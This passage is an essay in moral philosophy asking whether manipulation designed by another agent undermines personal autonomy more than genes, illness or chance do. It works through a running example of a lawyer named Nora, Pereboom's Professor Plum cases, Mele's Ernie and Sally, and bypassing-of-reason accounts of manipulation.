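# Does influence designed by another agent undermine autonomy more than impersonal causes do?

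## What is being asked, and why is the answer not obvious?

A person has personal autonomy when she governs her life by desires and values that are her own. Autonomy is a central value in the moral philosophy of Kant and Mill, and it matters in medicine and law, where people have to decide whose consent counts and when someone may override an adult's choice for her own good. An old difficulty with the idea is that nobody picks the desires she starts out with. They come from genes, illnesses, parents, neighbours and luck, and sometimes from another agent who set out to produce them, such as an advertiser, a preacher or a jealous husband.

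Designed influence is influence that an agent brings about to make someone want, believe or do a particular thing. An impersonal cause of a desire is one that nobody aimed at that desire. Many people feel that designed influence damages autonomy in a way that impersonal causes do not. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and those who think so disagree about why.

### One desire, four histories

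Nora, a tax lawyer in her forties, comes to want to leave the law and live by the sea. The desire could have any of four sources. She may have inherited a solitary temperament that was bound to make office life unpleasant. A chance illness may have changed her tastes, so that she now finds crowds unbearable and open water calming. She may have grown up in a fishing town and miss it. Or a company that sells coastal houses may have picked her out as a likely buyer and spent two years making her want one.

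In all four histories, Nora's desire has the same strength and the same place among her other desires. She gives the same reasons for it, and she would give it up if she learned the same facts about the sea, her savings or her health. Someone who examined only her mind on the morning she hands in her notice could not tell which history she had.

The fishing town counts as an impersonal cause of this desire because nobody there was trying to make a middle-aged lawyer quit. It is a slightly awkward example, since parents and teachers do try to shape children. If Nora's mother had schemed since Nora's birth to bring her home, the childhood would be a designed influence too.

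Garnett (2011), in *Taking the self out of self-rule*, uses a similar pair of cases. Connie, a character he borrows from the philosopher Alfred Mele, chooses an investment after careful thought, but relies on false figures that a respected firm designed to steer rational clients toward choices that profit the firm. A second investor reasons just as well from equally wrong figures, but got them from an out-of-date brochure. The only difference is that somebody deceived Connie. Anyone with a theory of autonomy must either treat that purely social fact as relevant to autonomy or give both investors the same verdict. If both lack autonomy, then honest mistakes take away people's autonomy, which is too strong. If both have it, then systematic fraud doesn't reduce autonomy, which many people find too weak. Nora's case is harder still, since she need not believe anything false.

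### What autonomy is

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), the considerations and desires that direct an autonomous person are part of her authentic self and not mere impositions from outside. Autonomy can apply to a single choice or to a whole life. An addicted smoker may run her life well in general but be unable to control this one habit. The two kinds of autonomy can also conflict. As Garnett points out in *The Autonomous Life*, a person may autonomously choose a life in which she will have less autonomy. Nora's case involves both kinds. The company gave her one desire, but that desire will determine where she lives and what she does for decades.

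The answer may also depend on how high we set the bar for autonomy. Basic autonomy is the status that lets an adult speak for herself and protects her from unchecked paternalism. To do that, it has to cover most adults. Autonomy as an ideal is complete authenticity with no distorting influence, which may be something nobody reaches. It would be surprising if the company had taken away Nora's basic autonomy. If she lost anything, it was probably some of her autonomy over this choice or some of her progress toward the ideal.

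Some authors use "autonomy" differently. Garnett argues that self-rule is a reflexive notion like "self-adhesive", a word that doesn't imply an envelope has a self to stick to. A self-reliant person is one who does not rely on others, and a self-ruled person may likewise be one whom no other agent rules. In this sense, an illness cannot reduce Nora's autonomy, however badly it impairs her judgment, but a company that came to rule her would reduce it by definition. It is clearer to use "autonomy" for government by one's own desires and "independence from others" for not being ruled by another agent, and to ask separately what each is worth.

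In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave an influential account of what makes a desire one's own. They argued that a person owns a desire when, on reflection, she wants it to be the one that moves her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that, on this account, only her identification with the desire matters, not its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups this account with others that base autonomy on harmony between a person's motives and her values, plans or cares. On all of these accounts, how she came to be who she is makes no difference, so if Nora endorses her wish for the sea, she is autonomous in all four histories. The same is true if autonomy depends only on whether she can now respond to reasons, because that ability is the same in all four.

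The standard objection is that a hypnotist could plant the endorsement along with the desire. John Christman responded that, roughly, a desire is a person's own only if she would not repudiate it after reflecting on how she came to have it. This test takes history into account, but it doesn't separate designed influence from other causes. Nora may learn about the company, feel furious with it and still want the sea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists similar cases as a difficulty for Christman. If she learned instead that a fever had changed her tastes, she might reject the wish as a symptom. Christman's test would then count the desire as her own when the company caused it, but not when the illness did.

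Incompatibilists hold that nobody governs herself if causes outside her control determine what she does. Like Frankfurt, they give the same verdict on all four histories, but theirs is the opposite of his. On their view, none of the four Noras is autonomous in a deterministic world, and the company only makes this general problem easier to see.

### Why responsibility is a separate matter

Much of the argument about manipulated people concerns blame, and conclusions about blame do not automatically apply to autonomy. John Martin Fischer, in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), takes moral responsibility to be, very roughly, a matter of being an appropriate target for responses such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. Suppose Nora walks out on a client the week before a hearing. The question about responsibility is whether the client may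 resent her, and the question about autonomy is whether her wish to leave was her own.

Fischer thinks that responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. His main evidence is weakness of will. Someone who acts against her own better judgment acts freely enough to deserve criticism, but it is doubtful that she acts autonomously, because she is not guided by what she considers defensible. He also complains that the two notions have "parallel literatures", with similar analyses and objections but little contact, and that philosophers who began with responsibility drifted into talking about the true self, which he calls "mission creep".

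Oshana (2002), in *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy*, separates responsibility and autonomy further. She argues that a responsible agent must meet standards of rationality that don't depend on what the agent wants or values, while an autonomous agent needs only instrumental rationality, the ability to pursue their own ends competently. She thinks people miss this difference because they confuse being an autonomous person with acting autonomously on one occasion, which is closely related to responsibility. Radoilska (2022), in *Autonomy and Responsibility*, defends a closer connection. She argues that self-government and accountability can rest on the same core of agency, although questions about autonomy mostly concern long periods of a person's life and questions about responsibility concern particular acts.

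The disagreement affects what we can infer about autonomy from responsibility. If Fischer is right, proving that Nora is not responsible for leaving in the company case would show that she did not leave autonomously, but proving that she is responsible would not settle whether she left autonomously. If Oshana is right, neither proof would settle the question without further argument. On both views, showing that a manipulated person can deserve blame does not show that she is as autonomous as anyone else.

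### Ordinary and global manipulation

The word "manipulation" covers two different things. Ordinary manipulation is everyday influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually criticize, such as guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, misdirection, or gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgment). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses "global manipulation" to mean the radical programming or reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states by supernatural intervention, neurological engineering or brainwashing. Global manipulation comes up mainly in the free will debate. In one well-known case, also from Mele, a goddess called Diana assembles a zygote atom by atom so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will thirty years later decide, on the basis of rational deliberation, to do exactly what she wants.

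Many people feel at once that something is wrong with Ernie's freedom in cases like his. But a guilt trip may not be a milder version of the same problem. Its target keeps nearly all her values and can use them to resist, whereas Diana has already planned for anything Ernie might use to resist her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still noted in its 2026 revision that few philosophers have explored how the two kinds of manipulation are connected. Nora's case falls between them. The company left most of her mind alone, as an ordinary manipulator does, but it gave her a desire strong enough to reorganize her life.

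### Nobody chooses her first motives

The most obvious complaint against the company, that Nora did not choose this desire, is true of the other three histories too. Garnett explains why in *Freedom and Indoctrination* with a regress argument.

He starts from a principle he calls No Radical Choice: a choice can be free, and a sound basis for praise or blame, only if at least one of the person's motives influenced it. "Motive" here covers preferences, desires and values. A choice that drew on nothing in Nora's existing character would be a kind of mental spasm, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that sort of freedom. Each of Nora's motives either came from something outside her choices or was acquired through a choice. Any such choice drew on an earlier motive, which itself came from outside her choices or from a still earlier choice. Nora has made only finitely many choices, so the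 chain ends at motives she never chose.

Suppose she wants the sea because she took up sailing at thirty, and she took up sailing because she liked being outdoors and alone. Perhaps she cultivated that liking as a student by choosing long walks over parties. She chose the walks because parties tired her, and she did not choose to find parties tiring.

This argument does not depend on determinism. The principle requires only that motives influence choices, even if they only make some choices more likely, so some randomness in the brain would not stop the regress. Appealing to a person's endorsement of her motives does not stop it either. If her endorsements ultimately rest on something she cannot endorse, her autonomy seems to begin in something with respect to which she is not autonomous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Ab Initio Problem. The remaining way to stop the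 regress would be for a person to create her own character from nothing, which Garnett regards as probably incoherent.

Garnett needs one more principle to get from the regress to the puzzle about manipulators. He calls it Strong Influence, and it holds that an action can be free even when the person's motives influenced it very heavily. This is difficult to deny. If duty, self-interest and inclination all motivate Nora to pull her drowning son out of the water, she is no less free for being almost certain to do it. Since a person's first motives come from outside her choices, and motives can heavily influence free actions, whoever supplied the first motives could heavily influence her free actions. Neither principle rules out a company or a goddess as the supplier.

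If an unchosen origin were enough to undermine the autonomy of a desire, temperament, illness and the fishing town would undermine Nora's wish as much as the company does, and nobody would have even basic autonomy. To avoid that conclusion, a critic of the company has to point to something else, perhaps that it bypassed her capacity to assess the desire or subjected her to another's will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every account of autonomy tries to say which influences undermine self-government and which merely contribute to it, and philosophers have not reached a consensus. They agree on paradigm threats such as brainwashing and addiction but disagree about what makes them threats.

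### Less control, less independence, or a greater wrong

Someone who objects that the company undermined Nora's autonomy may have any of three claims in mind:

- Designed influence leaves a person with less self-control than impersonal causes do, so that Nora is less able to examine, revise or resist her desire.
- Designed influence takes away a different good, independence from others, whatever happens to her self-control.
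- Designed influence wrongs her more. A company can wrong Nora, and a fever cannot.

People often treat these claims as the same, but each can be true without the others. Imagine that Nora decides to move, fears that she will waver, and hires a hypnotist to make her wish so firm that she cannot reconsider it. She now has less self-control. But she asked for the treatment, like the smoker in Garnett's paper who hires a hypnotist to help him quit. The hypnotist's will is therefore not foreign to her, and it is hard to see how he has wronged her.

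Independence can also be missing on its own. Garnett treats it as an ingredient of a flourishing life, and not, or not directly, as the absence of a wrong. Small children have very little of it, and he sees their parents' control over them, when it is for their own good, as justified paternalism. That control may well give the child more self-control later on. Ernie already has ideal self-control but, according to Garnett, far too little independence. Garnett also holds that moral responsibility does not require independence, so Ernie might fairly be blamed and still lack something important.

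Influence can wrong someone without reducing her autonomy. Suppose the company ran its whole campaign, lies included, on Nora after she had already made up her mind, and it had no effect. She would still have her self-control and independence, but she would also have a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of manipulation gives a less clear case, in which Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. He seems to support her autonomy overall, yet it would have been morally better to find another way. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues more generally that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy.

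People's reactions need to be interpreted with the same care. If Nora finds out about the company and feels violated, her anger is a fair sign that she thinks it wronged her. It is much weaker evidence that she had less control over her move to the coast than a woman who moved there after a fever.

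## Why think it makes no difference who or what caused a desire?

Perhaps the company did no more to Nora's freedom than the fever would have done, and her anger on finding out about it is only anger at a wrong. The most developed case for this view comes from the debate over free will, where philosophers built it for another purpose. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think that people could be free and responsible even if determinism is true, and the manipulation argument is an attempt to prove them wrong. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set it out in roughly these steps:

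1. A person whom someone has manipulated into an act is neither free nor responsible in doing it.
2. No difference that matters to freedom or responsibility separates this person from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible.

Incompatibilists support step 1 with a story about a manipulated person who still meets the usual compatibilist conditions: he deliberates, he endorses the desire he acts on, and he would have acted differently if his reasons had been different. Step 2, the no-difference premise, is what matters for Nora's case. If it is true, a designer at the start of the causal chain undermines autonomy no more than impersonal causes would.

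### Professor Plum's four histories

Derk Pereboom supports the no-difference premise with four stories about Professor Plum, who murders Ms. White for selfish reasons. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) quotes them from Pereboom's 2001 book. The stories differ only in the source of Plum's selfishness. In all four, he is often but not always selfish, moral reasons can move him when the selfish ones are weaker, and he approves of his desire to kill and could have resisted it.

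- Case 1: Neuroscientists created Plum and can produce his mental states from moment to moment with a radio-like technology. They press buttons just before he thinks about his situation, and this makes his reasoning selfish.
- Case 2: Neuroscientists created Plum but cannot control him directly. They programmed him to weigh reasons in a way that leads him, in the circumstances he eventually meets, to kill White.
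- Case 3: Plum is an ordinary human being. His home and community trained him rigorously to be just as selfish, when he was too young to prevent it.
- Case 4: Plum had a normal birth and upbringing in a deterministic world, and he turned out just as selfish.

Pereboom claims that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility. Cases 1 and 2 differ only in when the neuroscientists act. Case 3 replaces programming with training, but Matheson describes training as a sort of programming that takes longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes the principle behind these steps as treating like cases alike. If Plum is not responsible in Case 1, he is not responsible in Case 4 either.

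The designer's role in this series gradually shrinks to nothing. The neuroscientists meant Plum to kill White. In Case 3, his parents and neighbours may have meant him to be ruthless, but they had no particular murder in mind. In Case 4, nobody meant him to turn out any particular way. Nora's possible histories cover much the same range, from the company, to a scheming mother, to the fishing town, to an inherited temperament.

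Pereboom needs each step to leave no relevant difference, because several slight differences could add up to a large one. Fischer rejects the first step. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, because the mechanism that produces his decision is not his own, but that he can be responsible in Case 2. This is a serious objection to the four-case argument, but it doesn't support the view that designers are special, since Plum has a designer in both cases.

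Pereboom has revised Case 1 over the years. Matheson reports Kristin Demetriou's objection that if the neuroscientists produce each of Plum's mental states, his earlier thoughts no longer cause his later ones, and he isn't really an agent. In Pereboom's newer version, the neuroscientists press a button only once, just as Plum starts to deliberate, to make him more selfish. Pereboom compares this to the effect of disappointing news or a disgusting smell, which can make people behave worse without destroying their agency. He also stipulates that the equipment cannot deliver a larger dose, to block the objection that the neuroscientists would have intervened more strongly if Plum had been kinder.

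Each repair makes the neuroscientists' influence look more like an ordinary impersonal one. That supports the no-difference premise, but it also makes the verdict that Plum isn't to blame less secure, because people do blame those who behave badly after bad news.

### Removing the designer

One objection is that other people control Plum in the early cases, while nobody controls him in Case 4. Discussing similar stories, William Lycan wrote that we object to the victim being "the puppet of another person". He suggested adding a condition to the theory of free will so that such puppets do not count as free, though he admitted it looked somewhat ad hoc.

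Pereboom answers with a case in which a machine induces Plum's mental states. The machine came into existence spontaneously, without intelligent design, and everything else is as in Case 1 or Case 2. Pereboom expects people to find this Plum no more responsible than the others. A compatibilist could extend Lycan's condition to cover machines, but Pereboom sees no reason to do so except to get the result the compatibilist wants. Matheson thinks the whole argument depends on this extra case.

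De Marco and Cyr describe a similar natural-force case, which copies a manipulation case but has an accident make the same change. Their case is based on Mele's story about Sally, a very kind woman. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of a murderer called Chuck. She wakes up, sees no good reason not to kill a neighbour she dislikes, and kills him. Natalie is just as kind as Sally was, but a strange electromagnetic storm over her house makes the change. If neither woman is responsible, the simplest explanation is something both cases share, and so not the psychologists' involvement.

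Natalie's case involves a storm instead of a manipulator, so there is no one to blame. This also addresses the suspicion that readers of manipulation stories excuse the victim because they are focused on blaming the manipulator. Mele had tried to deal with that suspicion by suggesting that the manipulator might be "stark raving mad" and so not responsible.

Natural-force cases prove less than Pereboom wants, but they bear directly on Nora's case. Sally and Natalie undergo the same change, so comparing them tests whether having a designer matters. To test whether the overnight change matters, we can compare Natalie with a woman who had a normal upbringing, since neither has a designer. Someone could hold that Sally and Natalie are equally badly off, and both worse off than the rest of us. This person would reject the no-difference premise as incompatibilists use it, but would agree that having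 a designer makes no difference.

If designers make no difference, it is odd that the manipulation argument begins with a designer. De Marco and Cyr report that Stephen Kearns turned this point into a dilemma. If manipulation undermines responsibility, manipulated people differ from ordinary people after all. If it doesn't, incompatibilists should be able to tell an equally persuasive story without a manipulator.

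Pereboom explains that he uses the manipulator to persuade readers. Most people assume at first that wrongdoers deserve blame. The thought that prior causes determine everyone's acts may not change their minds, but a story in which neuroscientists manipulate a man named Plum might. Once readers have judged that Plum is not responsible, Pereboom removes the neuroscientists from the story and argues that readers should keep that judgment. Patrick Todd defends the same procedure. He says that the manipulator helps us see that something makes the victim unfree, but is not what makes him unfree.

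Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, objects that if we judged a victim not responsible because someone covertly controlled her, and we then learn that covert control is irrelevant, we have no reason left to keep the judgment. This seems right, so the case for parity has to rest on the examples of the machine and the storm, where any judgment that the agent is not responsible can't depend on a manipulator. Whether people make that judgment is partly an empirical question, which researchers have tested with surveys.

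### Ernie and Bernie

Natalie's story still contains a violent break in a person's life, but Mele's case of Ernie does not. Diana assembled Ernie's zygote so that he would do a certain act thirty years later. In *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, Torek compares Ernie with Bernie, whose parents conceived him in the ordinary way. In Torek's version, both men deliberate competently, decide to steal a wallet and steal it.

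Diana finished her work before Ernie was born. Nobody erased his values or interfered with his reasoning. De Marco and Cyr point out that she could not have bypassed his developed capacities, because he had none at the time. In principle, ordinary conception could have produced an identical zygote, atom for atom. Ernie's theft was also no more certain than Bernie's, since the story takes place in a deterministic world. The remaining difference is that only Ernie's theft was planned. The main attempts to distinguish the two men appeal to the kind of control that this planning gave Diana.

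Mele's version of the no-difference premise is that, for freedom and responsibility, the way Ernie's zygote came to exist does not differ significantly from the way any normal human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe. Together with the judgment that Ernie is not free, this implies that Bernie isn't free either. Mele does not draw that conclusion. He is somewhat inclined to judge that Ernie is not free, but not enough to accept it, and he is also agnostic about compatibilism.

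### The premise works in both directions

If the no-difference premise is true, Ernie and Bernie are both responsible or neither is, but the premise does not settle which. Pereboom thinks neither is. In his view, the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in the first three cases is that his act results from a deterministic process that goes back to factors beyond his control. Plum's act in Case 4 also results from such a process.

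Frankfurt draws the opposite conclusion in his 2002 reply to Fischer, which Cyr quotes in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*. Frankfurt writes that a manipulator may give a person a whole new character, and that the person is then responsible for the choices that follow from it, provided that he is wholeheartedly behind his desires and they are reasonably well integrated with the rest of his psychology. His reason is that we are all "fashioned and sustained, after all, by circumstances over which we have no control". He says such causes can change us radically without stopping us from being responsible agents, and that it is irrelevant whether they operate through natural forces or other people's deliberate designs. De Marco and Cyr quote an earlier passage in which he says much the same about how autonomous a choice is.

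Frankfurt's reason does not fully support his conclusion. Nobody controls the causes that first formed them, as Garnett's regress argument also shows, so a lack of control over those causes cannot distinguish designed people from everyone else, but something else still could.

Gary Watson, whom Cyr also quotes, has a stronger argument. Whatever conditions a compatibilist considers sufficient for freedom, people in a deterministic world could meet them. A sufficiently powerful being could create that same world on purpose by arranging its initial state, and the people in it would still meet those conditions. They would therefore be free even though someone had designed their whole lives. To avoid this result, a compatibilist has to add another condition for freedom, such as the absence of a designer or of something that only designers bring.

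In a 2008 reply that De Marco and Cyr summarize, Michael McKenna works through Pereboom's series in reverse. He argues that an open-minded person who considers Case 4 has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, and so should suspend judgment. If, as Pereboom claims, neighbouring cases don't differ in ways that affect responsibility, she should also suspend judgment about Case 1. McKenna thinks some manipulated people can be responsible, but this argument supports only agnosticism. For positive support, he turns to real people, such as some new parents and religious converts, who report radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled. He adds that our intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices and may be indecisive about cases as strange as Plum's.

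Cyr discusses Mele's objection to Frankfurt using an earlier version of Sally's story. Chuck, the murderer whose values the psychologists copied, had worked for years to rid himself of pity. The woman who received his values had done nothing to acquire them. Mele thinks that Chuck is responsible for killing and she is not, even though their minds are alike in every relevant way at the time. If he is right, a person's history matters, but the relevant part here is whether she shaped her own character. She would have had just as little say in it if a storm had changed her instead of the psychologists, so the objection gives no reason to treat designers differently from natural causes.

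In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) agrees with Frankfurt that manipulated people can deserve blame, but for a different reason. He thinks blame is a response to the ill will that people show us. If a woman with implanted values maliciously injures you, her ill will is real, and you can recognize it without knowing where her values came from. This is a good reason to think that origins don't matter to blame, but a weaker reason to think that they don't matter to autonomy, since someone could act with real malice on values that are not her own. De Marco and Cyr report a suggestion by Fischer that our intuitions about manipulated people are about their autonomy, not their responsibility. If so, proving that Ernie and Bernie are equally blameworthy would not remove the suspicion that Ernie is less autonomous.

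### Why chance does not help

All of these cases assume determinism. Kearns rewrote Ernie's story to test whether adding some chance would remove the problem. In his version, there is a small chance every few seconds that Ernie will become incapacitated. He never does, and he does everything Diana planned. Although his acts were not certain to happen, he seems to be as much her product as before.

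Kearns's Ernie can escape the plan only by breaking down, which gives him little real alternative. Cyr therefore gives him real choices in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*. Diana builds the zygote so that Ernie will have a character that makes her plan possible, and more likely to succeed than it would be with another character. At various points he could choose against the plan, and she would destroy him at once if he did, but he never does. She also secretly helps the plan along by making him ill just before a party where he would have met the love of his life, which would have made the planned act unthinkable for him. Cyr argues that this Ernie meets the conditions for freedom in the main libertarian accounts, which hold that people are free but would not be if determinism were true.

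A designer therefore does not need to make an act certain, because the heavy influence that Garnett's principle of Strong Influence allows is enough. Cyr quotes Neal Tognazzini, who says that an incompatibilist would still worry about a manipulator who made the act only 99 percent probable, because the agent would be at the mercy of "someone or something other than himself". Natural forces fit that description too, since a gene could make an act 99 percent probable just as a goddess could.

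Cyr does not share the intuition that his Ernie is unfree, and De Marco and Cyr concede that it is hard to build a version of this case in which Ernie meets the usual libertarian conditions and also seems not to be responsible. These doubts weaken the case as an argument against libertarians, but they don't affect the comparison between designers and nature, because one can add the same amount of chance to Bernie's life as to Ernie's.

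### What a critic of parity has to supply

Someone who thinks that the company undermined Nora's autonomy more than a fever would have must name a difference that is real, present in the cases and relevant to autonomy. A designer does not make the outcome more inevitable, since Bernie's theft was as inevitable as Ernie's. Poor reasoning distinguishes many brainwashed people from others, but Ernie reasons as well as Bernie does. Ernie does have a reason to resent Diana, while Bernie has no reason to resent anybody, so this difference is real and present. De Marco and Cyr mention an argument by the philosopher D. Alm that a reason to resent one's manipulation is enough to remove responsibility. But Ernie's reason for resentment may show only that Diana wronged him, and a critic would need a further argument to show that she made him less autonomous.

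Cases in which a natural force causes a desire make it harder to argue that designed influence is worse. If a storm or a spontaneously formed machine could also produce the difference a critic proposes, that difference may well undermine autonomy, but it doesn't make designed influence worse than other causes. If only a designer could produce it, the critic has to explain why it matters to governing one's own life, and can't just assume that control by another agent is worse. That may be easier for autonomy than for responsibility, since a province ruled by a foreign capital is less autonomous than one whose fortunes depend on the weather, and this distinction doesn't seem ad hoc.

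## Is bypassing reason the mark, if genes and chance bypass it too?

A critic of the company might say that the problem is how the desire got into Nora's head. People usually acquire values partly by thinking about them. They try a hobby, find it boring and drop it, or they hear an argument for giving to charity and are persuaded by it. Hypnosis and brainwashing bypass a person's reason, meaning they change her attitudes without engaging the capacities she uses to assess, accept or reject them.

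Mele, Fischer and McKenna all use this idea to explain what goes wrong in manipulation cases. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, describes the bypassed capacities as capacities to control one's mental life, such as the capacity to assess one's values, endorse them, and keep or change them in light of that assessment. On the bypassing view, manipulated people are not responsible for what they do, in part because they act on attitudes they acquired without using these capacities.

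### Chuck, Sally and Natalie

The contrast between Sally, the kind woman who wakes up with a murderer's values, and Chuck, the murderer who worked to become that way, is the easiest way to understand the view. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes a recent version of Mele's story that adds details about Sally. Her old character left no room for even a desire to do anyone serious harm. The psychologists left her memory intact, so her new desire to kill surprises her, but she checks it against her new values and correctly judges that it fits them.

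Sally therefore reasons well on the day of the murder. But the psychologists gave her those values overnight, and none of her own thoughts or choices contributed to the change. Chuck's values are just as bad, but he formed them through his own judgment and effort. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible when he kills and Sally is not. The bypassing view can explain this difference, but Frankfurt's account can't, because both killers endorse what they do.

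The same reason applies to Natalie, whose values changed because of an electromagnetic storm. She had no more chance to assess the change than Sally did. The bypassing view therefore gives the same verdict on both women, and that verdict doesn't depend on the psychologists' involvement. De Marco removes the references to a manipulator when he quotes Mele's condition for such cases, and he notes that Mele means the condition to cover cases without one.

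So someone who accepts the bypassing view can agree that Sally suffered a terrible loss, but can't say that she lost more than Natalie. In Nora's case, the view might even imply that the fever damaged her autonomy more than the company did. Suppose the company sent her brochures, invited her for weekends by the sea and introduced her to people who had moved there. She could think about all of it, whereas the fever changed her tastes directly and left her nothing to think about until it was over.

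### Carl's snacks

Bypassing reason can't be enough on its own to remove responsibility. Many everyday influences may well change what people want without engaging their judgment, and if each were an excuse, people would be responsible for very little.

Mele imagines a man called Carl, who has committed himself to eating no snacks for six months. Carl wants one a few times a day, and although he can always resist, occasionally he doesn't. A manipulator then starts flashing subliminal messages at him, which produce about one extra urge a day. Carl gives in to about 5 percent of these, so he eats roughly nine extra snacks over the six months. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for those nine snacks depends on whether the urges arose in the normal way or from the messages. The manipulator bypassed Carl's capacities but left him with his commitment, his other values and his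 ability to resist.

Mele's own condition therefore includes much more than bypassing. In the version that De Marco quotes, a person is not directly responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do that kind of thing.
2. She was responsible for having values like that.
3. Very recent bypassing, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed her values and made the act attractive.
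4. As a result, either she cannot do otherwise, or she can do so only because of values that the same bypassing produced and that are radically unlike the ones she lost.

"Directly" means that her responsibility does not come entirely from her responsibility for something else. Mele takes a special sense of "cannot" from Daniel Dennett's discussion of Martin Luther's supposed remark that he could do no other. In this sense, a person cannot do otherwise when her powers of rational control are working normally and she sees too clearly what the situation calls for to do anything else.

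Sally and Natalie meet all four conditions. Carl does not, since he wanted snacks long before the manipulator arrived and nobody transformed his values. Nora doesn't meet them either, because the company took two years to influence her and nothing in her old values ruled out living by the sea. Even if all its advertisements had bypassed her reason, the four conditions would not excuse her for walking out on her client.

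These conditions are about responsibility, but Mele's earlier account of possessing an attitude autonomously is closer to our question. On this account, a person's attitude is authentic only if she was not compelled to have it. Roughly, she was compelled if bypassing that she did not arrange gave her the attitude and left her practically unable to shed it. The Nora who hired a hypnotist to fix her wish in place passes this test because she arranged the bypassing herself. Nora also passes in each of her four original histories, since she would still give up her wish for the sea if she learned the right facts. The test again gives no reason to single out the company.

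### Whether nature bypasses everybody

Xiaofei Liu argues that bypassing theorists face a problem once they accept that natural causes can bypass an agent's control. He adapts Pereboom's case of a machine that no one designed, whose random radio signals happen to give Plum his character and prompt particular thoughts in particular situations. Plum murders White. Liu argues that a bypassing theorist who says Plum is not responsible must say the same about everyone in a deterministic world, because ordinary causes bypass their control too. She would then have to give up compatibilism.

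De Marco replies that the verdict depends on what the signals do. In one version, they suddenly replace values of Plum's that had ruled out any desire to kill White. Plum is then like Natalie, and the theorist can excuse him without excusing everyone else, because most people never go through anything similar. If the signals only gave him an occasional resistible urge, he would be more like Carl.

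This seems a good defence of the bypassing view. Genes, illnesses and chance can bypass everyone's reason to some extent without making everyone unfree, because Sally and Natalie are excused by a sudden and massive change that few people suffer. But the defence sorts cases by the size and speed of the change and what it leaves behind, not by who or what caused it.

The view also gives no reason to think Diana made Ernie less free, since he had no capacities to bypass when she designed him. De Marco and Cyr regard this as a problem, since many people feel that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie. Fischer accepts this result and holds that Ernie is responsible but Sally is not. Mele thinks this may be true.

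Exempting causes that act this early has an advantage. A theory that required people to have assessed their very first motives would run into Garnett's regress, and nobody could meet the requirement. But a designer who starts early enough then gets the same exemption as a gene. If Nora's mother began scheming when Nora was born, she could have done much of her work before Nora could evaluate anything.

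### Three ways to bypass reason in ordinary life

Real manipulators don't replace people's values overnight. People still say that manipulators get around their targets' reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several things this could mean:

- **No deliberation.** The influence produces behaviour without any input from the target's deliberation.
- **No conscious deliberation.** The target may deliberate, but the influence escapes her notice and so never enters her conscious thinking.
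- **Non-rational input.** The target deliberates, and the influence adds something to her deliberation that is not a reason.

The no-deliberation reading fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message to drink Coke sends people to the fridge. According to the Encyclopedia, the power of such techniques is almost certainly wildly exaggerated. If they did work that way, they would be clear cases of manipulation, but very little else would be. For example, Irving might try to get Tonya to change her plans by charming her, making her feel guilty, nagging her or threatening to sulk. Tonya thinks about what to do in each case, so on this reading Irving never manipulates her.

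Interpreting "bypassing reason" as bypassing conscious deliberation accounts better for misdirection and tricks of presentation, but people who are being nagged or guilt-tripped usually know it.

The non-rational reading easily covers guilt trips. Joseph Raz wrote in this spirit that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But on this reading, a lot of harmless behaviour also counts as manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does can put people off cigarettes without telling them anything new. Someone who asks a bully to imagine being bullied appeals at least partly to feeling. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview is trying to make an impression, though the suit is poor evidence of what he is like day to day.

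One could reply that emotions can be reasons too, so fear of lung disease is a rational input. In that case the health campaign doesn't bypass reason, but we then need to know which emotional appeals are manipulative, and this is close to the question the bypassing test was supposed to answer.

Some philosophers have responded by dropping the word "bypass". According to Massimo Renzo, a manipulator uses the target's rational faculties to make her respond worse to her reasons. This is closer to how guilt trips work than bypassing is. The Encyclopedia objects that there are many notions of reason, so an account like Renzo's is hard to evaluate until we know which kind of reasons the manipulator must interfere with.

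### The candidate who quotes Scripture

Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) describes a manipulator who depends on his targets' reasoning. Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very skeptical about God and the truth of Scripture, but he quotes the Bible at public appearances so that these voters will think he is like them. If they vote for him because of this, he has plausibly manipulated them.

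Gorin's "rational capacities" include the abilities to revise beliefs logically, to weigh options against one's own values and to act on the result. Jones's voters use all of these. They hear the quotations, infer that he shares their faith, and conclude that he would represent them well. Jones would not use the quotations if he thought the voters could not make these inferences.

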